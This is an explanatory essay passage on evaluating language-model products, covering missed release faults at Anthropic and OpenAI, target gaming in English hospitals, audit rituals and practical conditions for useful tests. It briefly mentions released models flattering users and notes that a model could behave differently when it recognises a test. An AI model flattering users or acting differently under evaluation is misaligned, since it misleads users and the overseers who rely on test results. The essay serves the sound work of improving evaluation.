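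Some bad releases pass because a fault that affects few requests can be hard to detect in the overall success rate. Suppose a model answers 90% of requests correctly on the right server and only 50% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls by about 0.3 percentage points. To detect a drop that small 80% of the time, a team would need well over 100,000 independent requests for each version. A test that bypasses the faulty routing wouldn't detect the drop at all.

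The bug also reached more people than the small average suggested. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got far more bad replies than others. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems, and it added a simple check for unexpected characters.

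Six months later, Claude Code got worse again because of three changes outside the model: less reasoning by default, a caching bug and an instruction to write shorter replies. Each got through for a different reason. Tests of the reduced reasoning showed slightly lower intelligence and much faster replies, and Anthropic judged that users would accept the trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after almost five weeks.

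The caching bug only affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal-only experiment, helped hide it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The instruction to write shorter replies included a 100-word limit for most final answers. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests than they had before the release.

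At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff could reproduce the problems users reported, despite the improvements it had promised in 2025. Continuous tests of the model's servers wouldn't have caught these faults, because they were in the product built on top of the servers. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests after every change to the system prompt. It also plans to have more staff use the exact public version, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the assistant less capable.

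A model could also behave differently when it recognises a test, but neither of Anthropic's accounts blames any of these missed faults on that.

### Why people release anyway

OpenAI released HH despite a warning from its expert testers. This wasn't strictly an override of a failed gate, because the testers had no required score. But OpenAI weighed the warning under the same pressures it would have faced if HH had failed a threshold.

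A delay causes the team obvious and immediate problems, while the harm from a bad release is uncertain and falls mostly on users. The final test also comes when it is hard to decide fairly, because the company may have announced a date and engineers may have spent months on the version. The company can't get those months back whatever it decides, so they shouldn't count in favour of release. Improvements in the new version can count, because users would still benefit from them. When OpenAI kept GG for its better maths and coding, it was weighing that benefit against the harm from flattery.

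Lambert points to the habits of AI researchers, whose main skill is raising scores on good benchmarks. They tend to trust what they can measure, and with so many measurements they can easily forget what they aren't measuring.

Competition adds to the pressure. In October 2025, two months after the less flattering GPT-5 came out, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year, and HH had done well on a similar measure.

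Lambert doubts that a wish to retain users explains HH. He blamed a mistake in training and evaluation instead, writing in May 2025 that the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies weren't thinking about user retention. Both accounts could be true, because the people who train a model don't necessarily decide whether to release it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, by April 2025 Turley's product team already treated the rate at which users returned as an important measure.

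Developers' published safety thresholds also show whether commitments survive when they would delay a release, although these thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, rather than accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Both companies cited competitors, and competition also makes a delay expensive. Still, The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed a release earlier in 2026 because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that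 OpenAI strengthened its protections and released it in September. Missing an acceptance threshold, by contrast, should stop the release.

These cases can't show how often companies waive failed gates. Most of them became public because users complained or because a cancelled launch made the news. If a company releases a version that failed a test and nobody notices any harm, outsiders will probably never hear about it. The same is true of a version that a company quietly holds back and repairs.

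A company can count its own waivers, though, and the number matters as much as the quality of its tests. Suppose the shop's gate catches 90% of bad versions, but managers waive three out of four failures, whether the version is good or bad. The gate misses 10% of the bad versions and managers release another 67.5% after they fail, so nearly 78% reach customers. Halving the share of bad versions that the test misses would lower that figure only to about 76%. With the original test, waiving one failure in ten would lower it to 19%.

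## When does evaluation improve a system rather than tick a box?

An evaluation improves a system if some possible results would stop a release or lead somebody to change a prompt, a document or a tool. Otherwise, it is box-ticking. A shop that never grants a waiver can still waste its time on testing. For example, its refund test may be so easy that every version passes, or it may have already announced the launch and be unwilling to withdraw the announcement.

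Suppose one new version in five is bad, and releasing a bad one costs the shop £30,000. The test costs £1,000 to run. It catches 90% of bad versions and wrongly delays 5% of good ones, at £4,000 per delay. If the shop acts on the results, the test prevents an average of £5,400 of harm per version and costs £1,160, including the delays. If the shop releases every version anyway and the engineers ignore the failures, the test loses £1,000 per version. Adding cases or improving the grader would increase that loss.

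A pass doesn't show whether an evaluation is useful or a formality, because most versions that reach even a good evaluation deserve to pass. Planting a fault reveals more. For example, an engineer at a shop could delete the exceptions from the returns policy its system uses, then submit that version without telling the graders. If it passes, the evaluation doesn't protect against that fault.

### How targets get gamed

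In work on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

Suppose the shop notices that customers who got a good answer rarely ask for a human, so it sets a target that at most 10% of chats include such a request. An engineer meets the target by moving the "talk to a person" button to the bottom of a menu. As Goodhart's law predicts, the request rate is no longer a good measure of answer quality. Customers with a dangerous heater also find it harder to reach somebody who can help, which is the kind of damage Campbell had in mind.

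Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet industry:

- **Ratchet effects:** planners based next year's target on this year's output, so managers avoided doing too well. A wise director, the saying went, delivered 105% of the plan but never 125%.
- **Threshold effects:** factories that were already above the target had no reason to stay far above it.
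- **Output distortions:** managers met the target by neglecting something that nobody measured, usually quality.

A team building a language model product can face the same incentives. If a contract raises the threshold to match the supplier's best score, the supplier has a reason to hold back some improvements until next year. A team that scores 98% against a threshold of 92% may switch to a cheaper model and let the score fall, unless a relative threshold prevents it.

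### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the British government gave each public health care organisation in England a star rating, a single score based on about 50 targets. A few key targets, including waiting times, counted most. Managers with poor results risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland didn't use these ratings, so Bevan and Hood could compare England with them.

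Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By early 2003, even the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as having waited over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

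However, much of the data came from the organisations being rated, and nobody audited it systematically. For 2004–05, official figures put 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but in a survey, only 77% of patients reported being within it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals drafted in extra staff for the weeks when waiting times were measured. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. When a target limited how long patients could wait on a trolley for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

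The worst harm came when one hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. Some of it probably was, because the share of surveyed patients who reported waiting less than four hours also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later. Auditors found that shorter waits had made patients more satisfied.

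These targets changed what hospitals did, so they weren't box-ticking. But managers could lose their jobs over a bad result, which gave them a strong reason to game the numbers. A gate with consequences needs better protection against gaming than one that everybody ignores. Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, some unpredictability in how and when inspectors measure performance, and visits in person, partly because staff often tip inspectors off about gaming. The shop can add unpredictability by drawing new gate cases that engineers haven't seen.

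### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people whether or not the work is any good. Checking the work itself is slow and takes expertise, so auditors often check the organisation's controls instead, such as whether a procedure exists and somebody signed the form. The organisation then learns to produce evidence that is easy to audit. It may leave this to a compliance office while everyone else carries on as before, or everyone may start to organise their work around the paperwork.

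An auditor at the shop might confirm that version 48 has a threshold statement, a test report and a manager's signature without reading any replies to customers.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows how a legal duty to audit can have little effect. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't set a pass mark or forbid tools that do badly, although other discrimination laws still apply. Its supporters hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools and help applicants avoid less fair ones.

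For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Employers largely judge this for themselves. In nearly all the published audits, the less successful group's selection rate was more than 80% of the comparison group's, a threshold often used as a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

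The city's checks missed a lot too. An audit published by the state comptroller in December 2025 showed that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

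The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows the harm that a paper exercise can do. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The air force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a document meant to identify its hazards and show that they were under control. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in London Review of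 Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The judge who had led the inquiry described the document's faults in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said the safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

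The inquiry found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces these passages and the inquiry's conclusion that careful work would have prevented the loss. That conclusion is easier to reach after an accident, and one crash can't show how often poor safety cases lead to disaster. But two-fifths of the risks were unresolved, and that could be seen without hindsight.

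Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", keep them short and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The shop could follow this advice by starting each release report with the worst remaining faults and having the staff who handle complaints help write it.

### What product teams do with their results

Teams that build on language models often want to act on a bad score but don't know what to change. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who develop such products, at companies ranging from startups to large corporations. They found that teams collected evaluation data but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model had caused the failures. An evaluation that doesn't show the cause of a failure may change nothing, even if everyone takes it seriously.

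In a study of Microsoft based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. In an older survey of people who evaluate text-generating systems, 77% did so mainly to report results in academic papers rather than to guide deployment. Most of those respondents were academics, so that figure is weak evidence about companies.

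*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 detailed case studies and a survey of the developers of 86 agents in use or on trial. Developers relied mainly on human evaluation for 74% of the agents. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare versions on real users.

Informal evaluation can improve a system. An engineer who reads 20 bad replies and rewrites the prompt has improved the system if the rewrite broke nothing else, but she can't easily check that without a fixed test set. Some teams in the case studies kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents, so they evidently acted on what they saw. But Pan and colleagues mostly reached successful teams through their own professional networks and events, and neither study measured how often a test result changed a release.

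### From a score to a repair

The shop can use a bad score to improve the assistant by reading and sorting the failures. Staff take a random sample of conversations, including some that nobody complained about, and write down the first thing that went wrong in each. The first fault matters most because it often causes later ones. If the assistant retrieves the wrong page, it will probably quote the wrong deadline and promise the wrong refund. Staff then group the faults by type, count each type and consider how much harm it does.

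The results might look like this for 100 bad warranty replies:

| First fault | Replies | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The search found the wrong page | 45 | The engineer responsible for retrieval |
| The page was out of date | 25 | The staff who write the website |
| The reply left out a condition that was on the page | 20 | The engineer responsible for the prompt |
| Other | 10 | Depends on the fault |

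The shop can check a suspected cause by changing one part at a time. If the assistant answers correctly when an engineer gives it the right page by hand, the search was at fault. If it still leaves out the condition, she should look at the prompt or the model. After a fix, the team tests new examples of the same fault and reruns the whole gate.

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025), by the consultant Hamel Husain, describes a company that improved its product this way. The company makes an assistant for apartment managers. Its team read the conversation logs and found that the assistant often failed when people asked for a viewing "two weeks from now". The team sorted the date errors, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate on dates from 33% to 95%. Husain teaches this method for a living, so his published examples are likely to be successes.

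In a larger example, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from consultation notes written by language models and sort the errors by type and potential harm. Their paper, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, reports rates of 1.47% for made-up statements and 3.45% for omissions across 18 experimental set-ups. By changing the prompts and the steps around them, the researchers brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. Those studies covered different consultations, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models would beat doctors on the same ones. The study is better evidence that sorting errors by harm helps a team find changes that reduce the serious ones.

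### Conditions for a useful evaluation

Six conditions seem likely to make an evaluation useful. Most of the evidence for them comes from other fields, and some is much stronger than the rest.

The first condition is that a decision depends on the result, because the other conditions can't help without it. Managers of English hospitals faced consequences based on waiting times, and reported waits fell quickly. New York's Local Law 144 attached no consequence to a bad audit, and few employers posted an audit. The comparison is loose because the two policies differ in many other ways. The shop's threshold statement meets this first condition by specifying in advance what action follows a failure.

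The test cases should also come from real use. There is good evidence for this. The detector of unfaithful text did far better on deliberate fabrications than on natural errors, and Maiorano's system did well on its question bank but rarely met the standard for promotion with simulated customers. But conversation logs contain nothing from customers who gave up on the website, and they may not include any questions about rare, serious dangers such as an electrical fire, so the shop still has to write those cases itself.

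People need to read the failures as well as count them. The evidence is mainly success stories, such as those above and DoorDash's discovery that its new model was sending searches in the wrong format. Teams that read hundreds of failures and found nothing useful are less likely to write about it. But reading takes little effort compared with the harm of a bad release, and it reveals broken tests, such as the grader that rejected "96.12".

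Experimental evidence supports keeping graders independent of the people who want to release a system. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose a group of plants, assigned each an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

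The experiment introduced several changes together, so its results can't separate the effect of independence from that of the repeat measurements. The shop can copy both. Its warranty specialists should report to the head of customer service instead of the product manager, and somebody else should regrade a random sample of their work.

Staff also have to be able to report a failure without being punished for it. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership recorded more errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding suggests that a low error count is not necessarily good news. Bevan and Hood argue that punishment can also lead honest managers to start gaming, because they see others benefit from it.

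This is compatible with the need for consequences, because they can fall on the version instead of the people who built it. A failed test should stop the release without reducing the engineer's bonus. A bonus for passing the gate on the first attempt would be a mistake, since it would give engineers a reason to dispute every failed case and avoid suggesting new ones.

Finally, the shop should compare its scores with what happens to customers. The gap between the 96% in official figures and the 77% in the patient survey emerged only because somebody asked patients. A good rating also didn't always indicate good care in areas it didn't measure. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their intensive care for adults.

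The shop has too few releases to check whether versions with higher scores serve customers better. With ten versions, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance. It can learn more from individual conversations. Suppose specialists grade 500 live replies and fail 50 of them. If 40% of customers who got a failed reply contact the shop again within a week, compared with 12% of the others, the grades reflect something that matters to customers. If both figures are 12%, the shop should review its criteria but not simply drop them, because a customer who believes a wrong refusal may never come back.

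### Tests that should fail and tests that should pass

A system should often fail a test meant to help engineers find its weaknesses. Suppose a customer-service assistant mishandles refunds split between a gift card and a bank card, which make up 1% of requests. A random sample of 400 requests will contain about four of them, so even a complete fix would raise the score by only about one percentage point, which random variation could easily hide. With 100 split-payment cases, an engineer comparing two prompts might see the number of correct results rise from 20 to 75. Cases that the assistant gets right with either prompt would not help her choose between them.

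A gate needs a different set of cases, mainly ordinary requests that the assistant already handles well, plus checks for things that must never happen. Nearly all of these should pass, so a failure is a clear sign that something has broken. If 120 cases fail every time, staff will get used to failures and may overlook eight new ones.

Combining the two sets can hide a serious decline. Suppose a test has 200 routine requests and 200 difficult ones:

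| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests correct | 196 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Difficult requests correct | 80 of 200 | 104 of 200 |
| Total score | 69% | 71% |
| Expected success if 95% of live requests are routine | 95.1% | 88.1% |

The new version gets a higher total score but would fail more than twice as many customers. Separate results would show this. The combined score also makes it hard to choose a sensible threshold, because 90% would block both versions and 65% would let both through.

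Mixing the sets also causes problems for engineers, who need to study the difficult cases closely but shouldn't see the cases used to decide a release.

Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends that teams start with tasks the agent often fails, then move them into the regression tests once it handles them reliably. The shop can do this with split payments after the repair, as long as it reports those cases separately from its random sample of ordinary requests. The engineers then need new difficult cases, which they can take from recent complaints and from conversations that staff had to take over.

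A gate that passes nearly every version may be working well or just ticking a box. To find out which, the team can keep a few deliberately broken versions and run them through the gate whenever it changes the gate. A good gate should stop all of them and pass almost every sound version.

### What compliance is good for

An evaluation that never changes the system may still be worth doing, because publishing the results lets outsiders check them. Because employers had posted their reports, New York State's auditors could find problems that the city had missed. Regulators and customers cannot examine a private analysis of failures, however useful it is to engineers.

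Shared rules make organisations comparable. Every English emergency department had to report against the same four-hour limit, so patients and ministers could see which ones were struggling, at least where departments reported honestly. Two companies that each define "an acceptable reply" to suit their own customers can't be compared that way. A common requirement can also set a minimum standard for organisations that would otherwise do no testing.

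Critics of bad compliance work often accept these arguments. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and recommended that the military keep them. Bevan and Hood suggest improving targets rather than abolishing them, and note that the alternatives also have problems. LSE quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who has no doubt that the English targets worked, because they made managers concentrate on waiting times.

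These benefits depend on somebody outside the organisation using the results. A bias audit might change an applicant's decision even if it wouldn't change the employer's, but only if the applicant can find it. The results also have to be true. Haddon-Cave argues that some military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security, and an organisation with no safety case would at least know it hadn't checked.

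Compliance work also takes time from the people who could be finding faults. If the shop's specialists have 50 hours for each release and spend 40 of them filling in forms, they have 10 left to read replies. The shop can avoid much of this paperwork by producing one short compliance report from the tests it already runs, listing the thresholds, scores, known faults and waivers.
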